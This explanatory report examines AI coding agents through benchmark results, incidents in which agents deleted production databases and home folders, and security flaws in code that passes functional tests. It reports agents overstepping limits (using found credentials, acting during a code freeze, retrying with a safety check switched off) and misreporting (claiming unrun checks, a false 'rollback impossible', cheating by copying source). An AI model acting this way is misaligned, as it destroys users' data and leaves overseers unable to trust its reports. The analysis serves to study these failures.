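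The share of fully correct projects is the relevant figure for someone who will use the code without reading it. This person doesn't have the hidden tests and can't tell a project that passes 387 of them from one that passes all 388, so they discover the flaw when they or their customers run into it. The share of tests passed is of some use to a programmer who intends to check and finish the work, because a project at 99% is usually closer to done than one at 50%. Even so, Yang, Lieret and colleagues consider it meaningful only for comparing models, since a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

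Complete success has its own weaknesses as a measure. It depends on how many tests the evaluators wrote and how strict those tests are, and a run can count as a failure because of one function that a particular user may never need. It also leaves out security flaws and anything else the functional tests don't cover.

### Where runs fall short

Of the 121 unsuccessful Zero2Repo submissions that the evaluators tested, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests. Yang, Shi and colleagues have not traced each failed test to its cause, but they point out that the requirements describe the tested behaviour, so the agents could have checked it before submitting. In the bug fixes that Zhou, Chong and colleagues studied, by contrast, the agent had to infer unwritten requirements. The Zero2Repo agents missed some requirements they had been given, which is consistent with the large share of missing features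 in Vibe Code Bench.

Another 51 runs produced no complete test result. The agent ran out of time in 28 of them and stopped without submitting anything in 19. Three hit a limit on the length of the model's reasoning, and one had its tests interrupted. Vals AI describes similar behaviour when models build web applications. Weaker models kept changing files until the time limit and ended without a working application, while others submitted with plenty of time left. More time alone does not solve the problem. Qwen3.8 Max worked for over 29 hours across the 17 Zero2Repo tasks and solved six, whereas GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 in just over four hours.

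When an agent adds a feature to existing software, the separate parts may be fine but not connected. Wang and colleagues give the example of a feature that must create its records by calling a particular function elsewhere in the project. If the agent omits that call, the feature may not work even if the rest of the code is good. Their method turns the agent's plan into automatic checks that each part exists, connects to the next one and behaves as intended. The improvement from 23 to 28 solved tasks suggests that such checks help, but most tasks remained unsolved.

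ProgramBench tests whether an agent investigates enough. The agent can run the original program any number of times, so it could discover any behaviour in the hidden tests by trying the right command. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475. A single call can run many commands, but 16 calls allow little exploration of a program with hundreds of tested behaviours. Neither model solved a task, so making more calls wasn't enough either. All the models did better on small tools than on large systems such as FFmpeg.

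Li and colleagues allowed 40 minutes for a ProgramBench task, compared with six hours in the original study. Claude Opus 5's runs lasted 38.7 minutes on average and passed only 1.8% of the tests. This low score probably reflects the time limit more than the model's ability.

In one of their runs, poor planning used up the time. Kimi Code, an agent that can delegate work to other agents, had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing genetic sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 helpers and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. When time ran out, only two helpers had reported back, and the main agent had not combined or tested anything. The program still built without errors, but it passed only 92 of 440 tests and lacked the command for transforming sequences.

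### Does self-testing explain success?

In Vibe Code Bench, agents can test their own application in the browser before submitting it. Across the 16 models, those that made more browser calls per application on average tended to score higher (r = 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation stayed at 0.72 after Tran and colleagues controlled for run time, so longer runs alone don't explain it. The number of file edits was almost unrelated to the score (r = 0.09).

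For example, GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. GPT-5.2 also built six flawless applications, compared with one for GPT-5.2-Codex. Tran and colleagues attribute this gap to self-testing, but their data are not enough to show this.

Models that test more also tend to score higher, which can help predict which of two models will do better. This correlation doesn't show that a given model would improve if it tested more. Models that are better at programming may also test more, and their programming skill could account for the scores. Failures may also reduce testing, because an application that never starts gives the agent little to click on. Three of the weaker models also had no usable way to view pages as images, which made browser testing less useful for them.

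The estimate is also imprecise. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.90, and even this interval assumes that closely related models are independent. The result does not carry over to individual runs either. A model might open the browser most often when its application has problems, so its runs with the most testing could be its worst.

A direct test of whether self-testing helps would have the same model build the same applications with and without it. In the paper's closest experiment, Tran and colleagues switched off the models' ability to see images on 20 applications. The scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking barely changed. This suggests that seeing the page helps some models, but switching off images isn't the same as preventing testing. Telling an agent to test may not be enough,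 because every model in Vibe Code Bench already had instructions to test its application before submitting.

The value of self-testing also depends on where the tests' expected results come from. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes a run on one NL2Repo task, which was to build a small library for managing settings. In 37 rounds, the model read the specification, wrote the library and 22 tests, and fixed the errors the tests revealed until all 22 passed. Because the model wrote both the code and the tests from the same reading of the specification, the tests could miss mistakes in that reading.

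Zhang and colleagues note that without an independent source of correct answers, model-written tests can show that code runs but not that it is correct. RepoZero has such a source, because the original library can compute the correct output for any input. Zhang and colleagues used it to build a loop in which one agent writes the code, another invents test cases, and the first fixes any failures. New software usually has no original to compare it with.

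### Fast progress and failures that look finished

Claims about what agents cannot do in one run are likely to become outdated quickly. Under the same 90% rule, the best Vibe Code Bench score rose from 61.8% in March to over 90% in June. The finding that no model could solve a single ProgramBench task held for only six days. Even cheap models have caught up with the leader from March. Muse Ember scores 63.96% under the stricter rule and builds an application in under three minutes for about five cents. A useful claim about one-run success therefore includes the model, harness, date and benchmark version.

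Complete failures have also become less common as models have improved. In March, better models scored higher on Vibe Code Bench mainly because fewer of their applications failed completely. In Zero2Repo, the strongest models no longer fail this way. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each run in two harnesses, made 102 attempts in total, and 71 succeeded. In all 31 unsuccessful attempts, the agent submitted a project that passed more than 92% of its tests. The 51 runs without a complete test result all came from other models.

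When an agent delivers nothing, the user loses some time and money but knows to try again or do the work another way. When a project passes 99% of its tests, the user has no such warning that something is wrong. A higher success rate also makes people more willing to rely on the result without checking it. Using code without reading it could therefore become riskier for a while even as the share of failures falls, although none of these benchmarks measures how users behave.

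Hidden tests can also miss cheating. Yang, Lieret and colleagues repeated ProgramBench with internet access but still told the agents not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so these rates are uncertain. A program copied this way would pass the tests, and its user might never learn where the code came from.

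Users often have only the agent's own report as evidence that the code works. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes building one database application with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tool reported in every round that its code was verified, but manual testing kept finding errors in the design and the code. The application worked satisfactorily after repeated rounds of testing and correction. This is a single case, and the model scores 58.88% on Vibe Code Bench, well below the leaders.

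Stronger models sometimes do the same. In an evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1 for Snorkel AI, Aich found runs in which the model had an essentially correct solution but failed at the last step. In some, it reported a check it had never run. In others, it broke a convention that nothing in the task pointed to. The model did best when the environment returned errors it could respond to.

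## Damage done while the code runs

An agent that deletes the wrong database does damage immediately, even if it goes on to finish the task, whereas the code left by a failed benchmark task can still be repaired. Users and companies have described a series of such accidents since July 2025. Most began with an everyday request, such as creating test data or refreshing a copy of a project, and the agent usually had more access than the request needed.

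### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic check on an agent's commands, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An *overeager action* is meant to help the user but goes beyond what they authorised. The agent understands the goal, but it uses a password it happened to find or deletes something in its way. In an *honest mistake*, the agent is wrong about what a command will affect. It believes that a database is only for testing when other people depend on it, or that a branch (a separate line of work on the code) is its own when it isn't. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page, file or other material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this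 last cause in practice.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, although the first also involved a misunderstanding.

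Five more examples, which Anthropic adapted from the log without sorting them by cause, show how ordinary the starting point can be:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague, and tried to delete it.
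- An agent whose login failed searched through settings files for other credentials instead of asking.
- An agent that wanted to share a script for debugging tried to post it to an outside website.
- When a safety check blocked the release of some software, an agent tried again with the check switched off.

An agent can do damage because it is overeager and acts without permission, because it is mistaken and lacks information, or both. For example, the agent that tried to cancel a job guessed which one the user meant and acted without asking. The distinction affects which safeguards work. A clear label on a live database helps an agent that would otherwise mistake it for a test copy, but does little to stop one that knows the database is live and considers the change helpful.

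### A live system mistaken for a test system

Developers normally keep at least two versions of a system. Customers use the *production* version, and developers try out changes on a test or *staging* version, where mistakes are harmless. Often only an address or password in a settings file determines which version a command reaches. The same commands work on both, so an agent connected to the wrong one gets no error message.

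The first widely known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where an agent builds and runs web applications. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had worked with the agent for nine days on an application for browsing a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing, and came back to find the database erased. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

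Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Nothing in the system had separated development from production. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a *rollback*, which returns an application to an earlier state, was impossible. But the rollback worked, Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already stated that rollbacks cover database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025).

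A year later, a developer described a more technical version of the same confusion, which Antipov (2026) reconstructs in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. While reworking the comparison pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure.

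The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structures. Prisma can compare a database's current structure with the one that results from the project's recorded history of changes. It replays that history in a scratch database, called a *shadow database*, which it empties first. The agent ran the comparison command but gave the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date history.

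The reset affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old history did not contain them. The episode took about ten minutes. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild and refill the site.

### A credential found along the way

A *credential*, such as a password or an access token, lets whoever holds it act on a system. Developers often leave credentials in files on their computers, and an agent that can read those files can use the credentials. The agent may therefore have far more access than its user intended.

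This happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The best source is the founder's own account, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, together with the reply from Railway, the company that hosted the database. On Friday 24 April 2026, events went as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging version when it came across credentials that did not match.
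2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage unit that holds a database.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single request that contained the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identification number. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
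5. The volume held the production database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. The newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

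Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane also confirmed the restoration. The deletion therefore turned out to be reversible, though neither the agent nor Crane had any way of knowing that at the time.

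Later retellings contain errors. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists significant data loss. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Crane and Railway disagree, however, about who was at fault. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

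The recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asked for the same kind of recovery after a command inside a database had erased its contents. The reply was that the situations were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot when someone deletes a whole volume. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the tables with a database command, as Claude Opus 5 did through Prisma, there might have been no snapshot.

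At the time, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume if a person made it through the website, but not if a program sent the same instruction. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions made by programs.

OpenAI found a similar use of credentials when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in July 2026. While working on a project, the model could not read some files in the cloud, so it searched the computer for credentials, found some in a hidden folder and used them without the user's permission. 李 (2026), in *大模型安全拉响警报*, takes this example from the model's *system card*, the document in which OpenAI describes its testing.

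### A clean-up that goes beyond the request

"Clean up", "old" and "temporary" do not specify which items to delete, so the agent has to turn them into a rule. The computer then applies that rule to everything that matches. The shop's agent, for example, treated everyone whose email address contained "test" as a test customer.

Several users have reported losing files after asking an agent to clean up. One gave Codex full access and asked it to remove generated "junk" from a project, and it deleted a small folder outside the project, according to a post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. Another user reported a much larger loss in the thread *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*.

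An agent can also start a clean-up that nobody requested. In July 2026, the developer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a small set of test data to try out an application on his own computer. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that the agent produced the data without trouble. After testing the application end to end, however, it started deleting data on its own initiative and wiped his production database. It could not restore a backup automatically, but Lemos had made one by hand an hour earlier.

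Precise instructions do not always prevent this. In another example from the system card, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in a data centre) named 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. This stopped programs that were running and removed working copies of code. The agent later conceded that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

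OpenAI had published these examples two weeks before the model's release. According to 李, the system card attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish tasks and to its treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI expected destructive actions to be rare, but found that the model went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### A path out of the working folder

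A delete command affects whatever its path leads to, which may be far from the project. The simplest case is a path that should not be in the command at all. One user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old project, and the post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* shows the command that ran:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are folders in the project. The fourth, `~/`, is the user's home folder, which contains their documents, desktop and saved passwords. The `-rf` options make the command delete everything inside the folders without asking for confirmation.

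A path can also sit in a *variable*, a name that stands for a value stored elsewhere. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, lost almost all the files on his Mac to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By the time the agent noticed and stopped the process, many files were already gone, and 鹭羽 reports that Shumer could not recover them. *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its model had deleted users' files and called the rare deletions good-faith mistakes.

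The most specific explanation comes from DoNews' *OpenAI回应GPT-5.6 Sol误删用户文件事件*, a short item written by a language model, so it needs some caution. It attributes the deletions to an error in overwriting `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home folder, while the agent had full access with no sandbox or automatic review active. For example, a script could set `$HOME` to a temporary folder and later delete whatever `$HOME` points to. If setting the variable failed, the script would delete the real home folder.

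Anthropic's models have caused similar accidents. In one, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory while the developer was testing protections against this kind of loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision".

The third possibility is a link, such as a Windows *junction*, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project for analysing stock options. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions that led back into the live project.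 The script followed them as if they were ordinary folders and deleted what it found there.

The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer concluded that the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script ran for 103 seconds, deleting about 540 files per second. It also damaged the project's version history, which was stored in the same folder, and the developer had no current copy anywhere else. The agent itself reported the damage, but only after the script had finished.

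### What incident reports can establish

These cases show how an agent can cause damage, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the runs that end without incident. If agents caused 50 serious deletions in a month, the news reports would look the same whether the agents had completed five million runs (a rate of one in 100,000) or 50,000 (one in 1,000).

Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents cause damage, because many of those calls presumably did what the user wanted.

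Published cases are also unrepresentative. People are more likely to post about a wiped computer than about one lost folder, and damage that nobody notices, such as a single customer's missing orders, is not reported. Popular products generate more reports than obscure ones, so counting posts is a poor way to compare models. Lemos wrote that nothing like this had ever happened to him with another model, but OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence than one person's experience that GPT-5.6 Sol was more prone to such behaviour.

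Some of these cases are better confirmed than others. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion of Lemkin's data, and Railway published the command that deleted PocketOS's volume. OpenAI reported the incidents involving the virtual machines and the borrowed credentials. It also confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files, but the details of Shumer's and Lemos's losses come from their own posts.

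The reports about the Claude Opus 5 database and the 48,218 files each rely on a single Reddit user's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the user has since deleted the post about the 48,218 files. The forum reports about Codex, Cursor and the command ending in `~/` are no better supported. The mechanisms are still plausible, because Prisma does empty a shadow database and junctions do point to other directories. The accounts are therefore useful warnings even if some of the numbers are wrong.

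A user acting in good faith can blame the wrong program for lost work. In March 2026, someone reported that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. Bob (2026) called the evidence thorough in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*. The evidence included more than 95 log entries at exact intervals, a live reproduction and an analysis that seemed to rule out other programs. The user later found that the cause was a tool he had written and left running on the same computer.

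An agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging version. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. When asked to explain an action, a language model produces plausible text that may not match what led to the action. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback would work. Commands and logs are better evidence of what happened.

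As far as the published accounts show, none of these incidents involved prompt injection. Such attacks may be underreported, because an attacker who steals data through an agent has good reason to keep quiet and the user may never notice.

### Would a review before execution have stopped the damage?

The answers in this table are judgements based on the accounts of each case and on the assumption that a person had to read each step with some care and approve it.

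| Incident | What the reviewer would have seen | Would review have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 | A deletion of machines the user had not named | Almost certainly |
| PocketOS | A request containing "volumeDelete" in a task that called for no deletion | Probably |
| Replit | A change to the database during a freeze | Probably |
| Lemos's database | A clean-up he had not requested | Probably, if the command showed which database it would reach |
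| Home folders | A delete command containing `~/` or a variable | Likely for `~/`, less so for a variable |
| Claude Opus 5 database | A comparison command with the live database's address in one option | Doubtful |
| 48,218 files | A script to delete an old copy, which the task seemed to require | Unlikely |

Review works best when the action plainly does not fit the request. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to understand virtual machines to notice that 5, 6 and 7 have been confused with 1, 2 and 3. Antipov (2026), in *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных*, similarly says a person would have spotted the GPT-5.6 Sol error immediately. This may be too confident where the command contained only a variable, because the reviewer would have had to work out its value at that moment.

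Review also has to happen before the code runs. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, and Shumer's agent interrupted its own process too late to save most of his files.

Lemkin had asked for this kind of review, but his instruction to show every change first made no difference because it was only text given to the model, and the harness did not enforce it. PocketOS had also written safety rules into its project. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A permission prompt is different because the harness holds the command back until the user answers.

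The last two cases in the table are harder for a reviewer to catch. The Prisma command had "diff" in its name, which programmers associate with comparing things without changing them. To see the danger, a reviewer would have had to know that Prisma empties a shadow database and recognise that the address was the live database's. Many developers who delegate database work to an agent would probably have approved the command.

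The junction script would have looked even more harmless, because the developer wanted a fresh mirror and deleting the old one was a reasonable first step. The danger was in how the script handled 614 links that did not appear in its text. A preview of the files to be deleted might not have helped either, since files reached through a junction appear under the mirror's own path. A recent copy on another machine would have saved the project even if the developer had approved the script.

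## Security flaws in delivered code that works

An agent can finish its task without damaging anything and still deliver code that an attacker can exploit. For example, the shop's deletion page works for anyone who finds its address. In tests on features that human programmers had once written insecurely, the best agents of September 2026 wrote insecure code in more than half of the solutions that passed every functional test.

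### Why functional tests miss these flaws

Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling home devices, keeps an error log that can contain sensitive data. An early version used a few lines of code to find the log file and serve it at a web address. A functional test that requested the address would receive the log and pass. However, the web server sent files of this type without the login check that protected other pages, so anyone on the network could read the log.

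A security test would catch this flaw, but a developer who thinks of writing one has probably already thought of the flaw. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.1 avoided it when writing the same feature. Before changing anything, the model read the code that handles logins and the code that sends files, and found that such files bypass the login check. None of the other agents in the comparison delivered a secure version.

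Other flaws come from doing steps in the wrong order rather than from a missing check. When a program in Vyper, a language for blockchain contracts, builds a list from that list's own elements, the compiled code must copy the contents before it records the new length. If it records the length first, the program can write beyond the end of the list. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, notes that every functional test in the Vyper project still passes with the two steps swapped.

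Code that gives correct answers can still be insecure if its response time reveals information. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a password check that an agent wrote for the web framework Django. The check correctly rejected accounts without a usable password, but it did so faster than it handled other login attempts. An attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

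An agent that corrects its code until the functional tests pass gets no sign that flaws like these are there.

### How SusVibes works

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, from flaws that programmers had already found and fixed in real software. They started with more than 20,000 published security fixes and narrowed them down to Python projects in which the fix came with new tests. They then turned each fix into a task:

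1. They went back to the version of the project just before the fix, which still had the flaw.
2. An agent deleted the whole feature from that version.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature. It worked from the flawed version, so that the request would not give away the fix.
4. A third agent checked that every line of the corrected feature followed from something in the request. If a line didn't, the process started again with a larger deletion.
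5. The researchers ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional and the security tests, the flawed version had to fail only the security tests, and the corrected version had to pass everything.

People also read all the security tests. Some accepted only the original developers' way of fixing the flaw, so the researchers rewrote them to accept other secure solutions.

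The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the developers' own solutions average 175 lines, about 30 of which belong to the security fix. Tasks have an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. The agent makes one attempt of up to 200 steps, during which it can run and correct its code, but it doesn't see the security tests.

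Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in the harness SWE-agent wrote the most working code, with a functional pass rate of 57.0% and a secure pass rate of 11.8%. The share of its working solutions that were insecure was therefore

1 − 11.8/57.0 = 79%.

Of the 106 solutions that worked, 84 failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness had a slightly higher secure pass rate of 12.9%, the best of the 12 combinations, although only 37.1% of its solutions worked. The average across all 12 was about 8%.

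The models that solved the most tasks didn't write the most secure code. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues looked only at tasks that all four models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest functional scores, but 30.4% of its solutions to these shared tasks were secure, compared with 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is rough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any harness, and the shared tasks are probably easier than the rest.

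### Scores through 2026

Endor Labs, a security company, has rerun SusVibes with newer agents throughout 2026. It has a commercial interest in the results, and its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) advertises the company's product as "the security harness your coding agent is missing". However, the tasks and tests come from university researchers and the original software projects, and Zhao and colleagues found an even larger share of insecure solutions than most of the reruns did.

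The reruns differ from the original study in several ways. Endor Labs uses a version with 200 tasks from 108 projects, covering 77 types of weakness. It leaves some tasks out of the scores because their security tests require details that an agent could hardly guess. The September scores correspond to 179 tasks. Endor Labs also removes solutions that an agent copied or remembered rather than worked out.

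The agents in the reruns are told to follow security best practices, but not that the feature once had a flaw. Zhao and colleagues also gave their agents a short general reminder about security, so the instructions differ less than they seem to. According to Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, agents in the reruns can use the functional tests while they work. This probably helps explain their high functional scores, and a user whose project has few tests shouldn't expect the same.

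The table shows Zhao and colleagues' result, then some of the reruns. The GPT-6 Astra scores are from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026).

| Test | Model and harness | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
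| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

Fable 5.1 scored 37.4%, meaning that 67 of its 179 solutions were secure. Later posts give 36.9%, which is one fewer secure solution. With 179 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 45%, so the benchmark can't distinguish Fable 5.1 from GPT-6 Astra, but the rise since April is too large to be only chance.

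Part of the rise comes from better programming, since code has to work before it can count as secure, but most of it comes from better security. From Claude Sonnet 4 in February to Fable 5.1 in September, the functional pass rate grew by a factor of 1.6, while the secure share of working solutions tripled, from 14% to 43%.

An agent's functional score is still a poor guide to how secure its code is. In Cursor, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had functional pass rates of 84.9%, but their secure pass rates were 24.0% and 11.2%. Functional tests also don't show which working solutions are secure. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, and a user who saw only the test results could not have told the 89 insecure ones from the rest.

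### Fixes the model remembers

The fixes behind SusVibes are public, so a model may have seen them in training and reproduce them. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reports 182 confirmed cases in which an agent recovered an existing fix instead of writing its own. In 137 of them, the agent recalled the fix from training. In most of the others, it found the fix in the project's version history or on the web, which the instructions had ruled out.

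Some of the evidence for recall is hard to explain any other way. In a task from the project Plone, the model reproduced the original developers' comments about which file types a browser may display, although nothing in the request mentioned them. Other solutions contained the flaw's official catalogue number. In a task from the project Mako, the agent instead found an installed copy of the finished software in its working folder and copied the function character for character. It then wrote that the copy confirmed its own earlier reasoning, but the record of the run contains no earlier draft of the function or idea for it.

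Removing remembered fixes can change which model scores higher. Doing so lowers Claude Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, putting Fable 5.1 ahead. GPT-6 Astra's rate didn't change, because a check of 16 suspicious solutions confirmed no cheating. Compagna partly credits Codex's sandbox, which makes it harder to look up fixes in the version history or on the web.

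Remembered fixes affect the newest result most. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix. Removed solutions count as failures, which probably explains most of the drop in the functional score since Fable 5.1. Of the working solutions that remained, 43% were insecure, the only figure in the table below half. This doesn't show that Fable 5.2 writes more secure code, because its secure pass rate is the same as Fable 5.1's revised 36.9%, and the remaining tasks may differ from those whose fixes it remembered.

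A user who receives a remembered fix is just as safe as one whose agent worked out the same fix. The higher scores are therefore reasonable for features that closely resemble well-known open-source software. New software has no published fix for the model to remember, so the lower scores are the better guide. Even these may be too high, because remembered code is much harder to spot when the model has reworded it than when it includes copied comments.

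### Telling the agent about the danger

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of asking for secure code that went beyond their general reminder, using Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In one, the agent received a list of all the weakness types in the benchmark, picked those that seemed relevant to the task and tried to avoid them when writing the code. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved.

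| Warning | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, five more of its solutions were secure but 13 fewer worked, a drop of seven percentage points. Some insecure solutions became secure, while some that had been both correct and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have concentrated on security and overlooked ordinary requirements or unusual cases. Naming the right weakness for the agent reduced the share of working solutions by only 1.6 points, and six more solutions were secure. Both security gains are small, and chance could account for much of them.

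The agent was poor at predicting security weaknesses. It picked an average of 7.2 types per task, when a task typically involved only one, and still often missed the right one. Even when the agent had the right type, nearly three quarters of its working solutions were insecure. A weakness type is only a general category. "Broken access control" would fit the Home Assistant log, but the agent would still have to discover that the web server sends some files without a login check.

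Losing some working code may be acceptable, because the user finds out that a feature fails its functional tests before relying on it, whereas a security hole can stay hidden for years. Trading a few working solutions for a few secure ones may therefore be sensible, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. These results also come from a single model released in 2025. Newer models may respond better to warnings, but the Endor Labs reruns can't show whether they do, because all their agents received the same general advice.

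### Would people do better?

For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues selected only features that a human programmer had originally written with working but insecure code. The original programmers would therefore score 100% on the functional tests and 0% on the security tests, which makes an agent with a secure pass rate of 37% look good by comparison.

The comparison is unfair to the programmers because the benchmark includes only features that people first wrote insecurely. For the same reason, the 57% for Fable 5.1 doesn't apply to ordinary code, where many features offer few chances to create a security hole and others have well-known safe solutions. The figure does show that when a programmer has already made a security mistake in writing a feature, a leading agent makes the same mistake more often than not.

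A proper human baseline would have programmers who had never seen the projects write the same features under the same conditions. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Endor Labs ran such a test, so SusVibes can't show whether agents write more or fewer security flaws than people do.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, tried to make the comparison with people more exact. They point out that a flaw usually first appears in an earlier version than the one just before its fix. A programmer may have introduced it years earlier, when the project was in a different state, while responding to a different request. They therefore searched each project's history for the change that created the flaw. To confirm it, they checked that an attack exploiting the flaw worked on the version after the change and failed on the version before it.

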